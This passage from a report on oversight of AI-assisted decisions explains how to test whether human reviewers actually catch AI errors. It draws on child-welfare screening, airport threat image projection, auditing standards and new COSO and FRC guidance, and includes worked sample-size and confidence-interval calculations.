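Reviewers may have formal authority to override a score but still find it easier to agree with it. Allegheny County DHS cites interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. They also felt that the county gave little weight to their feedback on the tool.

Agreeing with an algorithm can also protect decision-makers from blame. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision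 if the algorithm had recommended it.

More scrutiny of reviewers does not necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct before trial changed little. Managers who publicly criticise only failed overrides could similarly push reviewers to agree with risk scores without improving their decisions.

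A control could set out the reviewer's authority in four rules:

1. The reviewer's rejection of an AI output stands unless a named senior person changes it and records why.
2. Agreement and disagreement require the same form, the same amount of explanation and the same approvals.
3. Nobody sets a target for the number of overrides or uses a reviewer's override rate in an appraisal.
4. When a decision causes harm, the organisation investigates it in the same way whether the reviewer followed the AI output or rejected it.

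The second rule conflicts with Allegheny's original requirement that a supervisor approve a screener's decision to close a flagged report. That requirement had a good reason behind it, because closing such a report by mistake could leave a child in danger. But the organisation can base approval on the possible harm instead of on disagreement with the score. For example, it could require a supervisor to approve the closure of every report about a child under four, whatever the score. This would catch some dangerous mistakes that follow a low score, which the original rule would have missed. It would also take more of the supervisors' time, which the organisation would have to include in its workload calculation.

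A tester can compare the effort of agreeing and overriding by using practice files, half of which call for agreement and half for an override. The test should time only the steps after the reviewer has decided. If agreeing takes two minutes and overriding takes eleven, a reviewer who disagrees eight times a day spends an extra 72 minutes on those cases. Reviewers under a quota would have a strong reason to avoid overriding. The organisation should simplify the override process until the times are close, rather than add pointless steps to agreement.

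Penalties for overriding are harder to detect because a manager may never write them down. The tester can compare the appraisals, shifts and promotions of reviewers who override often with those of colleagues who handle similar cases. Confidential interviews are also necessary because this comparison would miss reviewers who are too afraid to override at all.

### What the log contains and who reads it

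Regulators such as the ICO want organisations to log overrides, but the log should cover agreements too. A useful entry would contain:

| Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A unique case number, and whether the reviewer had a choice | A reliable count of real decisions |
| The AI output as displayed, with the inputs and software version | Finding a technical fault later |
| The reviewer's decision and the direction of any override | Weighing the two kinds of error separately |
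| A reason that cites a fact in the source material | Checking whether the reviewer used the evidence |
| Any permitted aim that the score leaves out | Judging the decision by what the reviewer was trying to do |
| The later outcome, with its date and source | Estimating whether the decision was right |

The displayed score matters because a later calculation may not reproduce it. In Allegheny, researchers could recalculate the correct scores for earlier reports, but they could not recreate the scores the faulty tool would have displayed.

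Requiring a reason for every agreement takes time, though one sentence is often enough. At 80 decisions a day, an extra minute for each would add 80 minutes of work for the office. "I agree with the score" should not count as a reason, because it contains nothing a tester could check against the file. Reviewers may start pasting in stock phrases, so a tester should regularly compare a sample of reasons with the source material.

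The people who maintain the AI system should read the log every week and look for overrides that cite the same problem. If several Allegheny screeners had recorded that families with long histories were receiving low scores, the county might have found the database fault sooner. Every few months, someone who doesn't manage the reviewers should examine case outcomes, including those from a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, and compare them across groups.

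Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not find out what happened to families after making their recommendations, and so had little opportunity to improve. In 2024, the county planned to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken performance. This is a good plan if "performance" includes children's safety and whether the override achieved the aim the screener recorded. Feedback based only on later removals would train screeners to imitate the score and make them less likely to notice when it was wrong.

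## Airport X-ray screening: measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives. Real threats are too rare to show whether a screener would notice one, so software adds weapons to some of the images. During these tests, screeners can find out within seconds whether they were right, whereas Allegheny's call screeners seldom learned whether they had been right about a family. Airport screeners check bags rather than AI outputs, but the rarity of real cases is a problem for any test of human review.

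### How the software tests a screener

CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, described a simulation of the job in which screeners had 12 seconds to decide whether a bag was OK. If they thought it was not, they also had to mark the prohibited article and classify it as a gun, a knife or a bomb.

Threat image projection (TIP) tests airport screeners while they work. The software inserts an image of a threat, such as a pistol, into the X-ray scan of a passenger's suitcase. The screener either responds to the image or lets the bag pass. The screener then sees a message explaining that the image was a test, and the system stores the result.

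*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* allows two kinds of test image. A fictional threat image shows only a threat article, which the software inserts into the scan of a real bag. A combined threat image shows a whole bag with the threat article already inside. Airports may use combined images only where screeners cannot see the bags entering the machine, because they could otherwise notice that the bag in the image is not on the belt. The image library must also be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same combined image twice within 12 months.

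Other rules cover what screeners see and who runs the system:

- The articles appear in varied positions, and nothing warns the screener that a test is coming.
- The message tells screeners whether they found a planted threat, missed one, or responded when the software had planted nothing. After a hit or a miss, the test image stays on the screen until the screener clears the message.
- Screeners log in with a unique identifier, and the system keeps their individual results for at least 12 months.
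- Only authorised staff can manage the system, and a national authority regularly checks that the images are realistic, relevant and up to date.

TIP can also replace the six hours of image training and testing that screeners otherwise need every six months. This is allowed only if the TIP library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on a machine that uses that library.

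The published TIP rules do not set a minimum catch rate for screeners. The Commission keeps some detailed requirements in a separate, unpublished decision, which may set one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended the regulation in February 2026 but left the TIP rules unchanged.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with volunteers, who missed a far larger share of targets when few images contained one than when half did. Later experiments found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. This may be because people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner or need stronger evidence before reporting one.

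Automated detection can make it harder for a screener to catch the explosives the software misses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 bags contain explosives, and software flags nine of them along with 500 harmless bags. The rate of explosives falls from one in 1,000 among all bags to one in 9,491 among those the software did not flag. A screener who checks the unflagged bags almost never finds explosives, and the lack of an alarm suggests that there are none to find.

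Screeners may also assume the alarm detects more than it does. EU rules require explosive detection systems to find explosives, so a bag containing a knife may produce no alarm. The rules do require an alarm when a bag's contents are too dense to analyse. AI systems that help make decisions about people should similarly alert the reviewer when they cannot read a document, instead of producing a confident guess.

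In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers caught far fewer cancers when the software had missed them. Screeners may not react the same way, but an airport or a lender should test for this effect by planting errors both in cases the software flagged and in cases it did not flag, and reporting the two catch rates separately.

Seeded errors may also make reviewers more attentive. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites research in which experts became less vigilant because an automated system was reliably right, and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. An office whose AI system seldom fails could seed errors so that reviewers have some to find.

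### The 20-minute limit

The European Commission also normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes without reviewing images. This limit applies only when images arrive without interruption.

A screener who spends 12 seconds on each image can review 100 images in 20 minutes. A screener who takes the shortest permitted break after every full 20-minute period reviews images for 40 minutes in each hour. An airport therefore needs 1.5 times as many screeners to keep one machine running continuously as it would without the limit. Screeners can do other work during the break.

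A lender could copy the form of this rule, a maximum reviewing period and a minimum break, because a tester can check both against the system's logs. There is little reason to copy the X-ray time limit itself, since spending 12 minutes on a loan application is a different task. To see whether its own limit is too long, the lender could compare catch rates early and late in a reviewing period. It would need about 200 seeded errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 80 per cent. At 40 seeded errors a month, that would take ten months, so the lender should set a cautious limit in the meantime.

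### Writing errors that resemble the real ones

Seeded errors are best modelled on mistakes the AI system has already made, which a tester can find in override records and successful appeals. For the lender whose system mistakes a fortnightly wage for a monthly one, the tester copies a closed application, replaces the applicant's identifying details and gives the AI system the wrong pay period. The system then writes a summary and recommendation, which the reviewer receives with the correct payslips. If the tester changed only the income in a finished summary, the recommendation might contradict it, making the error easier to spot than a real one.

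An entirely invented applicant is equivalent to a combined threat image. It gives the tester more freedom, but a reviewer who looks the applicant up in another system and finds nothing will recognise the test, so the tester has to create matching records wherever a careful reviewer might look.

The errors should vary in type and difficulty. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires the same variety in the image test that screeners take for certification, and the test must cover every category of prohibited article relevant to their work. For the lender, the types of error might include a wrong number, another applicant's document, an outdated rule and an omitted fact.

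The mix also affects the score. Ghanem's paper, which is about software security, gives a model of what happens when reviewers struggle with the same cases as the AI. These invented figures apply it to 2,000 loan applications:

| | Plain files | Complicated files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| AI errors | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 10% | 50% | 46% |
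| Errors that reviewers miss | 1 | 45 | 46 |

A tester who planted equal numbers of errors in plain and complicated files would find that reviewers missed 30 per cent, and would expect 30 of the AI's 100 errors to get through. In fact, 46 would. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap as a ratio:

ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

The ratio here is 46 ÷ 30, or about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the seeded errors were a fair guide to the real ones. The tester could bring the ratio to 1 by planting nine errors in complicated files for every one in a plain file.

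### Keeping the test away from real people

The TIP message appears after the screener responds, so nobody needs to search a bag for a projected weapon. In an office that reviews AI outputs, a test case could lead to real action in more ways. A reviewer might phone the applicant about a payslip, or approve a refusal that then goes out in the post.

The lender should keep a register of seeded cases, hidden from reviewers, and its letter and payment systems should block any case in the register. Telephone numbers and email addresses in the seeded cases should lead to the tester. Before launch, someone should try to send a letter from a seeded case by every available route. After each round, the tester should account for every seeded case and remove it from the lender's statistics and from any data used to retrain the AI system.

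Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests instead of the errors, for example from a case number out of sequence or an unusually tidy payslip. To check for this, the tester can give an experienced colleague 20 pairs of files, each pair containing one real AI error and one seeded error, and ask which is which. Someone guessing would get about ten pairs right, and would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If the colleague gets 15 or more right, the tester should find out what gave the seeded files away and rewrite them.

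Test images also need maintenance when screening technology changes. A British government project listed on Contracts Finder, the UK's public procurement site, aims to update TIP guidance, partly because newer equipment could affect how images appear and how systems collect scores. In October 2025, a European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) task force endorsed two new TIP guidance documents, according to ECAC's *Review of key security initiatives latest technical task force outcomes* (2025). A lender should check its seeded files after every update to its AI system or review screen.

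An organisation that writes its own test may make it too easy. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists a library of fictional threat images approved for British aviation screening equipment. A financial regulator or trade body could maintain a similar library of AI errors for lenders, as long as it kept the files confidential and replaced them regularly.

### What 34 out of 40 means

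Suppose the lender plants 40 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 34, a catch rate of 85 per cent. Another 40 errors would probably give a somewhat different result, so the lender also needs an interval that shows the uncertainty. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the catch rate (0.85), n is the number of seeded errors (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. If the lender's standard is 90 per cent, this test cannot establish whether its reviewers meet it.

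| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Does the test settle a 90% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 80% | 65% to 89.5% | Yes, not met |
| 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% | No |
| 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87% to 99.6% | No |
| 40 of 40 | 100% | 91% to 100% | Yes, met |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% | Yes, not met |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% | Yes, met |

With 40 seeded errors, only a perfect score would demonstrate a catch rate of 90 per cent. The lender can combine five months of results to reach 200 errors, but it should fix that number in advance, because a manager who can stop the test whenever the score looks good will eventually get a good score by luck. Until the result is clear, the lender should treat the standard as unproven and keep any additional safeguards, since a wrong guess would harm applicants.

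A small test can still reveal a large weakness. Suppose the 40 errors included ten of each type, and reviewers caught every wrong number and outdated rule, nine of the misplaced documents and only five of the omitted facts. If all four types were equally hard to catch, fewer than 1 in 100 tests with six misses would have five or more in a single type. The catch rate for omissions is very uncertain, with an interval from 24 to 76 per cent, but the lender has good reason to change how reviewers check for them.

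As in the competence tests for radiologists, the tester must also count false alarms, so that nobody scores well by rejecting everything. Ghanem includes matched cases without flaws for this purpose. A loan office can instead use correct outputs from the ordinary queue if someone rechecks a sample of them. A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted error, much as CASRA's screeners had to mark the article's location. Otherwise, reviewers who reject 20 per cent of outputs for mistaken reasons would get credit for about eight of the 40 seeded cases without noticing the errors.

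The interval also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If they all come from the same four reviewers, it may be too narrow as a guide to how new staff would perform.

### From airports to AI review

Ghanem recommends tracking reviewers' catch rates on seeded faults over time as a sign of vigilance, and periodically measuring their catch rates without AI as a sign of competence. The paper does not report a trial of this proposal. Regulators such as the ICO also suggest "mystery shopping", but only as an option. The hospital staff who faced planted drug hazards and the radiologists who read mammograms with misleading AI outputs, both described earlier, took similar tests. Those tests took place outside ordinary work, whereas TIP tests screeners while they are checking passengers' bags. The method has therefore been used in practice, but its use with images does not show how well it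 would work for long written files.

Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers override an AI system with how often it is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides a fallible system is not reviewing. That does not follow when the number of cases is small. If an AI system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a reviewer has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases. Seeded errors avoid this ambiguity because the tester knows that each reviewer had at least one error to find.

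### Objections to planting errors

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as *Counting the Bandages* warned. The lender can check this by having a second team recheck a random sample of the reviewers' decisions, then comparing the share of real errors the reviewers missed with the share of seeded errors they missed. If they miss 15 per cent of seeded errors but 30 per cent of real ones, the seeded errors are too easy.

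Planting errors also makes errors more common. If the lender's system makes 40 errors in 2,000 recommended refusals, planting another 40 raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2 per cent to almost 4. Reviewers may search harder as a result, and the score will overstate what they would catch without the test. The lender can reduce this distortion by planting fewer errors over a longer period. It could also run the tests permanently, so that applicants benefit from any extra attention.

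Staff may object that their employer is trying to trick them, and the Dutch authority's warning about close monitoring makes this a reasonable concern. The lender should announce that tests take place, explain their purpose, and keep only their timing and content secret. If a reviewer catches four of five errors in a month, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 38 to 96 per cent, which is too wide to justify discipline. EU rules require airports that use TIP for training to give screeners their results, and allow those results to count towards recertification. A lender could start by using individual results only for coaching, and reserve any consequences for reviewers who repeatedly fail a longer test.

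At 12 minutes per case, reviewing 40 seeded cases adds eight hours a month to the 400 hours spent on the 2,000 real ones. Preparing the tests may take longer. If a tester needs 45 minutes to write and check each file, 40 files take 30 hours. The lender can reduce that time by giving the same files to several reviewers, as long as they work separately and do not discuss them. Four reviewers could each receive the same ten files, which would take the tester seven and a half hours to prepare. But the results would cover only ten different errors, so the lender would learn less about the variety of mistakes its reviewers can catch.

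## Company accounts: how auditors test a manager's review

Airport software tests screeners by inserting threats for them to find. Auditors of company accounts usually test a manager's review after it is finished, so the test depends on whatever errors the figures happened to contain. American auditors learned how much evidence such a test requires after their regulator found that many had collected too little.

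### When a signature passed for a control

Federal law has required American public companies to keep internal accounting controls since the 1970s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies need an independent auditor's opinion on those controls. Many of these controls are reviews, in which a manager compares the month's figures with a budget and looks into the differences. If the manager records only a signature, an auditor can easily mistake the signature for proof that the review works.

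Alert No. 11, the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), lists poor testing of managers' reviews among the faults its inspectors frequently found. The alert reports on 309 audits from the 2010 inspections. In 46 of them (15 per cent), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls, and in 39 of those 46 it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The two failures are connected because auditors who trust a company's controls check fewer of its figures directly. The alert does not give the number of the 46 cases that involved a signed review.

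The problem continued after the alert. In *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016), the Center for Audit Quality told auditors to keep focusing on controls with a review element, and the PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2021 Inspection Observations* (2022) still listed audits of internal control under common deficiencies. The rules have changed little. The PCAOB has renumbered the standard behind the alert as AS 2201, and amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 alter a paragraph on planning and add a new one at the end but do not change the rules for testing controls.

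### What auditors ask about a review

An auditor first asks which error the review is meant to find. A manager who checks that customers' debts are recorded correctly may never consider whether those customers can pay, so the review could work well for finding recording errors but be useless for finding debts that are unlikely to be paid.

Auditors next assess the review's precision, meaning how small an error it can detect. A review of sales at each branch is normally more precise than a review of total sales. Precision also depends on the trigger, the smallest difference that the manager must investigate. A trigger close to the amount that would make the accounts misleading leaves little margin, because several errors below the trigger can add up to more than that amount.

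The auditor then considers whether the reviewer has the competence and authority to do the job. The two PCAOB texts do not list objectivity among the qualities to check in a reviewer, but they require it of people whose tests the auditor wants to use, such as the company's internal auditors. Under AS 2201, an auditor should not use the work of someone with little objectivity, however competent. An organisation that tests its own human-review control should apply the same rule to its testers.

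Auditors must also test the data that the manager reviews. PCAOB inspectors found audit firms that had tested a manager's review but not the computer query that produced the report the manager reviewed. If the query leaves out a branch, even a careful manager may not notice. Allegheny County's faulty database queries created a similar problem for its call screeners.

Finally, the auditor looks for evidence of what happened after the manager found a difference. A circled number shows that the manager noticed the difference, but the auditor also needs to know how the manager explained it, whether a document supports the explanation, and whether anyone corrected the accounts.

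### Rewriting "the finance director reviews the monthly report"

The alert works through a monthly review of expenses at a company with four branches. The following version uses invented amounts and assumes that an error of $500,000 would make the annual accounts misleading. "The finance director reviews the monthly report" becomes testable in eight steps:

1. State the purpose: to find expenses that staff have recorded twice, in the wrong month, at the wrong branch or not at all.
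2. Set the level of detail. The director checks five types of expense at each branch, which makes 20 figures. In the company total, an excess at one branch could cancel out a shortfall at another.
3. Fix the expected figures. The director uses a forecast approved before the year began, because a manager who can revise the forecast afterwards can make any difference disappear.
4. Set the trigger. The director investigates any figure that differs from the forecast by $10,000 or more in the month, or by $20,000 or more since the start of the year.
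5. Name the reviewer and a deputy. Both understand the branches' costs and can order a correction, and neither prepared the figures.
6. Check the report. Before the review, an accountant confirms that all four branches are included and that the totals match the accounting records.
7. Set the deadline: the fifth working day of the next month, before the company closes the month's accounts.
8. Keep evidence of follow-up. For each difference that meets the trigger, the director records the cause, attaches a supporting document and notes any correction.

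The second part of the trigger, the yearly limit, is necessary because small differences accumulate. With only the monthly limit, 20 figures could each be almost $10,000 too high, a total of nearly $200,000. Three such months would exceed $500,000 without triggering an investigation. The yearly limit keeps the total of uninvestigated differences below $400,000 (20 × $20,000).

These limits apply to differences from the forecast, which are not always errors. If a branch's actual wages fall $30,000 below the forecast and someone records a $30,000 payment twice, the total matches the forecast and the director has nothing to investigate. The alert warns that comparisons with budgets may not be precise enough for complex or unpredictable accounts, and that the auditor may also need to test other controls.

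The reviewer of an AI-assisted decision also needs something to compare with the output. An underwriter can calculate an applicant's income from payslips, and the lender can require an investigation if the AI summary differs from that figure by more than, say, $50 a month. A job applicant's file contains no such figure to compare with a "fit" score, so the closest substitute is probably the reviewer's own provisional judgement, recorded before they see the score.

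### What each kind of test can prove

Applied to the finance director's review, the four methods of testing in AS 2201, from weakest to strongest, give the following:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the director about the review | Whether the director understands the rule | Whether the review took place |
| Watch the director do one | Whether the director can follow the rule | What happens in other months, with nobody watching |
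| Inspect the records | Which differences the director investigated, and what followed | Whether the director missed a difference |
| Do the review again from the same data | Whether the director missed a difference or accepted a poor explanation | Errors that the data or the trigger hides from both people |

The ranking is a guide to the strength of the evidence, but a weaker method can still reveal something that a stronger one misses. A tester who repeats the director's review may reach the same answers without learning that an assistant did the work, which watching or asking could reveal. If a lender's system does not record the order of steps, watching could show that underwriters look at the AI recommendation before they calculate the income.

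An auditor who checks the accounts directly and finds no errors also cannot conclude that a control works, because there may have been no errors to catch. Similarly, a quarter without successful complaints does not show that a lender's underwriters read the payslips.

Evidence also becomes outdated. PCAOB inspectors found an audit team that had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year end and then only asked whether anything had changed. AS 2201 allows auditors to rely on asking alone when the risk is low, but otherwise they need further evidence for the remaining months.

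### Why 59 cases

AS 2201 states that more testing provides more evidence and that riskier controls need more evidence, but it does not set a number of cases to test. A tester can calculate that number after deciding how often the control can be allowed to fail and how confident the conclusion has to be.

Suppose a lender requires its underwriters to open the payslips before every refusal. If they fail to do so in a share f of refusals, a refusal chosen at random passes the test with probability 1 − f. When the lender has many refusals, the probability that n randomly chosen ones all pass is

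(1 − f)ⁿ

The tester decides that a failure rate of 5 per cent is the most the lender could tolerate, and wants 95 per cent confidence that the real rate is lower. A sample without failures should therefore have at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring if f is 5 per cent. The tester needs the n for which

(1 − tolerable failure rate)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable failure rate)

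Here that is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95), or 58.4, which the tester rounds up to 59. Other choices give these sample sizes:

| Tolerable failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

The formula is valid only if all the cases pass. With one failure in 59, the real failure rate could be as high as 7.8 per cent at the same confidence level, so the tester cannot claim that it is below 5 per cent. But one failure does not prove that the rate is above 5 per cent. Even if underwriters skipped the payslips in only 1 per cent of refusals, 45 per cent of samples of 59 would contain at least one failure.

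A tester who wants to allow for one failure should plan a sample of 93 from the start. If the tester instead plans 59 cases and adds another 34 only after finding one failure, the control has two chances to pass, and one with a 5 per cent failure rate would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, but the auditor must consider what each failure means. An underwriter who forgot to check one file may need a reminder. If the system let the underwriter issue a refusal without opening the payslips, the same gap may affect every underwriter. The lender should fix it before another sample is drawn. In either case, the lender should reopen the application.

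The formula is of little use for the finance director's review, which happens only 12 times a year, so the tester can examine all 12. The 240 figures in those reports, 20 in each, are not independent cases, because a director who skips the March review misses all 20 of that month's figures.

Even if all 59 sampled refusals pass, the lender can conclude only that underwriters probably followed the procedure in more than 95 per cent of refusals. They could have opened every payslip and misread it. Repeating the reviews would reveal some bad judgements, but the sample may include few wrong AI recommendations. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a sample of 59 contains about one wrong recommendation on average and has a 30 per cent chance of containing none. The lender therefore still needs seeded errors, because an underwriter who opens every document and then accepts every recommendation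 could easily pass.

### New guidance on generative AI

The main American framework for internal control comes from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. COSO released guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) advises organisations to treat AI outputs as claims that need evidence, and to match the amount of human checking to the risk. It also recommends that people who can change an AI system's settings should not approve its outputs.

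COSO distinguishes between relying on an AI system and merely using its suggestions. If software matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them after seeing only the software's output, the company is relying on the AI. The company then needs the same standard of evidence as for other financial controls, including a record of the prompt, settings and model version. If an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries, COSO classes this as non-reliance and accepts that less evidence may be enough.

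If software matches 10,000 entries and an employee repeats 100 of the matches, the company still depends on the software for the other 9,900. The sample can support a conclusion about the accounts as a whole. But if each match were instead a decision about a person, repeating 100 would not mean that a human had made the other 9,900.

COSO also recommends sending outputs to a human when the system's confidence is low. In one of its examples, software that found termination clauses in contracts worked well on clean files but much less well on scanned faxes, so the company sent faxes with low-confidence results to a reviewer. This is a sensible way to direct attention, but COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong, and reviewers who see only low-confidence outputs will miss those mistakes. The organisation should also have them check a random sample of high-confidence outputs.

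The guidance names automation bias as a risk, but one of its suggested measures, the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, has the weakness that the PCAOB's staff warned about in 2013. Another, the percentage of summaries that reviewers correct, is as ambiguous as an override rate. COSO also recommends periodically checking how well people operate controls, and seeding errors would be a good way to do this.

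The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has concentrated on the AI tools that auditors use. Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FRC's 2025 guidance explained how firms should document the development of such tools. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, defines a "human in the loop" as someone who directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs while it is running. This includes someone who only instructs the system, so an organisation could meet the definition without anyone checking the result.

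The FRC recognises that a human can make an AI system's output worse. When a system carries out a task in several steps and stops for a person's approval along the way, an auditor who approves a step because of automation bias can introduce a mistake into every later step. The guidance also describes an AI tool that assesses a company's controls one by one and overlooks a weakness they share, because nobody asked it to look for one. Two reviewers who rely on the same AI output share a weakness of this kind.

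According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026), human review is one of four ways to gain confidence in an output, alongside system design, certification, and staff education and governance. Firms use professional judgement to decide how much of each they need. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) adds that accountability for audit quality is unchanged. This lets firms adapt but gives outsiders no minimum standard to test against.

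In the United States, regulators have mainly raised the question of how auditors can keep a human in the loop. The PCAOB speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* raises it while describing companies that use generative AI to help draft financial reports. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the PCAOB's acting chair warned that AI could erode auditors' scepticism if it influenced their judgement without strong governance. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* notes that existing standards still largely govern AI in audits, although the PCAOB asked in 2026 how it should update them. Many respondents wanted AI near the top of the PCAOB's agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

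### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead people who use the accounts, a threshold they call materiality. A $10,000 mistake may not matter in the accounts of a company with $50 million in sales, but a person wrongly refused a $10,000 loan goes without the whole amount. Errors in accounts can also cancel out in a total, whereas wrongly approving one applicant does not help another who was wrongly refused.

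A tolerable failure rate therefore means something different when the cases are people. If a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year, a rate just under 5 per cent could leave almost 1,000 of them without the promised review. The lender can use the percentage to decide how many files to test, but it still owes every one of those applicants a review. Where a computer can check a requirement in every case, such as whether the underwriter opened the payslips, the lender should have it block any refusal that fails the check. Testers can then spend their time repeating a sample of the reviews.

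Random samples can also miss small groups. Suppose 40 of the 20,000 refused applicants have a protected address that the AI system misreads as missing. A random sample of 59 has an 89 per cent chance of including none of them. An auditor might reasonably ignore an account too small to affect the total, but the lender should examine all 40 files.

Companies can also correct and reissue their accounts. The corrected accounts replace the old ones for later users, but an investor may already have sold shares because of the wrong figures. A lender can reverse a refusal too, but by then the applicant may have lost the home they wanted to buy. Under AS 2201, the correction of a material error in published accounts is a sign of a serious weakness in the company's controls. A lender should likewise treat each successful appeal as a possible failure of its review, and find out whether the underwriter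 could have caught the error before the refusal went out.

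## A complete review control for a benefits decision, with its tests

A hypothetical council pays housing support to people who cannot afford their rent. An AI system reads each household's documents and, each week, recommends refusing 250 new claims and stopping existing support in 150 cases. The council's only safeguard is the sentence "Staff will check the output." A tenant who wrongly loses support can fall behind on rent within weeks, long before an appeal succeeds.

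The control below replaces that sentence. Its wording, staffing and results are invented. Its pass marks are illustrative, and other organisations should not copy them.

Before writing any rule, the council should rate the harm the AI system could do without a reviewer. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, recommend this order for AI systems in drug development. They treat human review as a control that needs its own validation, never as a reason to skip assessing risk. They also rate a system by what it could do with its access rights if other controls failed. If the council's system can log in to the payment database, it can stop someone's support, even if every document describes it as an adviser, so the council should remove that access first.

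Recent frameworks like this one help find gaps, but they have had little testing. Burugupalli and colleagues applied theirs to four workflows themselves and did not establish whether other assessors would reach the same ratings. Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Neither group measured whether reviewers caught more errors, so the council has to measure that itself.

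The head of housing support owns the control, a review manager runs the team of reviewers, and a system manager looks after the software. An internal auditor, who reports to none of them, runs the tests.

### Which cases, and who reviews them

| Clause | Exact wording | Evidence | Test | Pass mark (illustration) | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | "Reviewers catch recommendations that are wrong because of a misread income, another person's document, an outdated rule or an omitted fact." | Reviewers' decisions on seeded errors | Plant 200 errors a quarter, 50 of each type. Count a catch only if the reviewer identifies the error. | 85% overall and for each type, with the whole 95% interval at or above that level | Head of housing support |
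| 2. Cases | "A reviewer examines every case in which the AI system recommends refusing or stopping support." | A review record for each refusal and termination | Match the full list of refusals and terminations with the reviews | 100% | Head of housing support |
| 3. Qualification | "The reviewer has decided housing claims without AI for at least a year and has passed the council's competence test in the past six months." | Staff register and test results | Match the reviewer in every record with the register | 100% | Review manager |
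| 4. Independence | "The reviewer has not worked on the claim before, records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, and has no target for savings, refusals or agreement with the system." | Times of both steps, written targets, appraisals | Compare the times in every case. Read all targets and appraisals. | 100%, and no such target | Review manager |

The council could save time by sending reviewers only the recommendations about which the system seems unsure, but the number of cases to review would be hard to predict. For an experiment in *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one AI model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight reasonable configurations, and marked for review every answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The share marked ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent, which for the council would mean reviewing anywhere from four to 164 cases a week.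 Some of this variation may come from how the experiment extracted the scores, because some configurations produced reasoning before the answer, but an office could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

Clause 4 has a weakness. Only possible denials reach the queue, as with Cohere Health's Medicare reviews, so hiding the recommendation keeps the system's reasons and figures from reviewers, but they can still infer its conclusion. Adding an equal number of cases that the system recommends paying would hide the conclusion too, but would double the work. The council accepts the weakness and uses seeded errors to find out how much it matters.

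### What has to happen before the decision

| Clause | Exact wording | Evidence | Test | Pass mark (illustration) | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Moment of review | "No refusal or termination takes effect until a reviewer has approved it. Existing payments continue while a case waits." | Times of the approval, the notice and the payment change | Run the timestamp test on every case | 100% | System manager |
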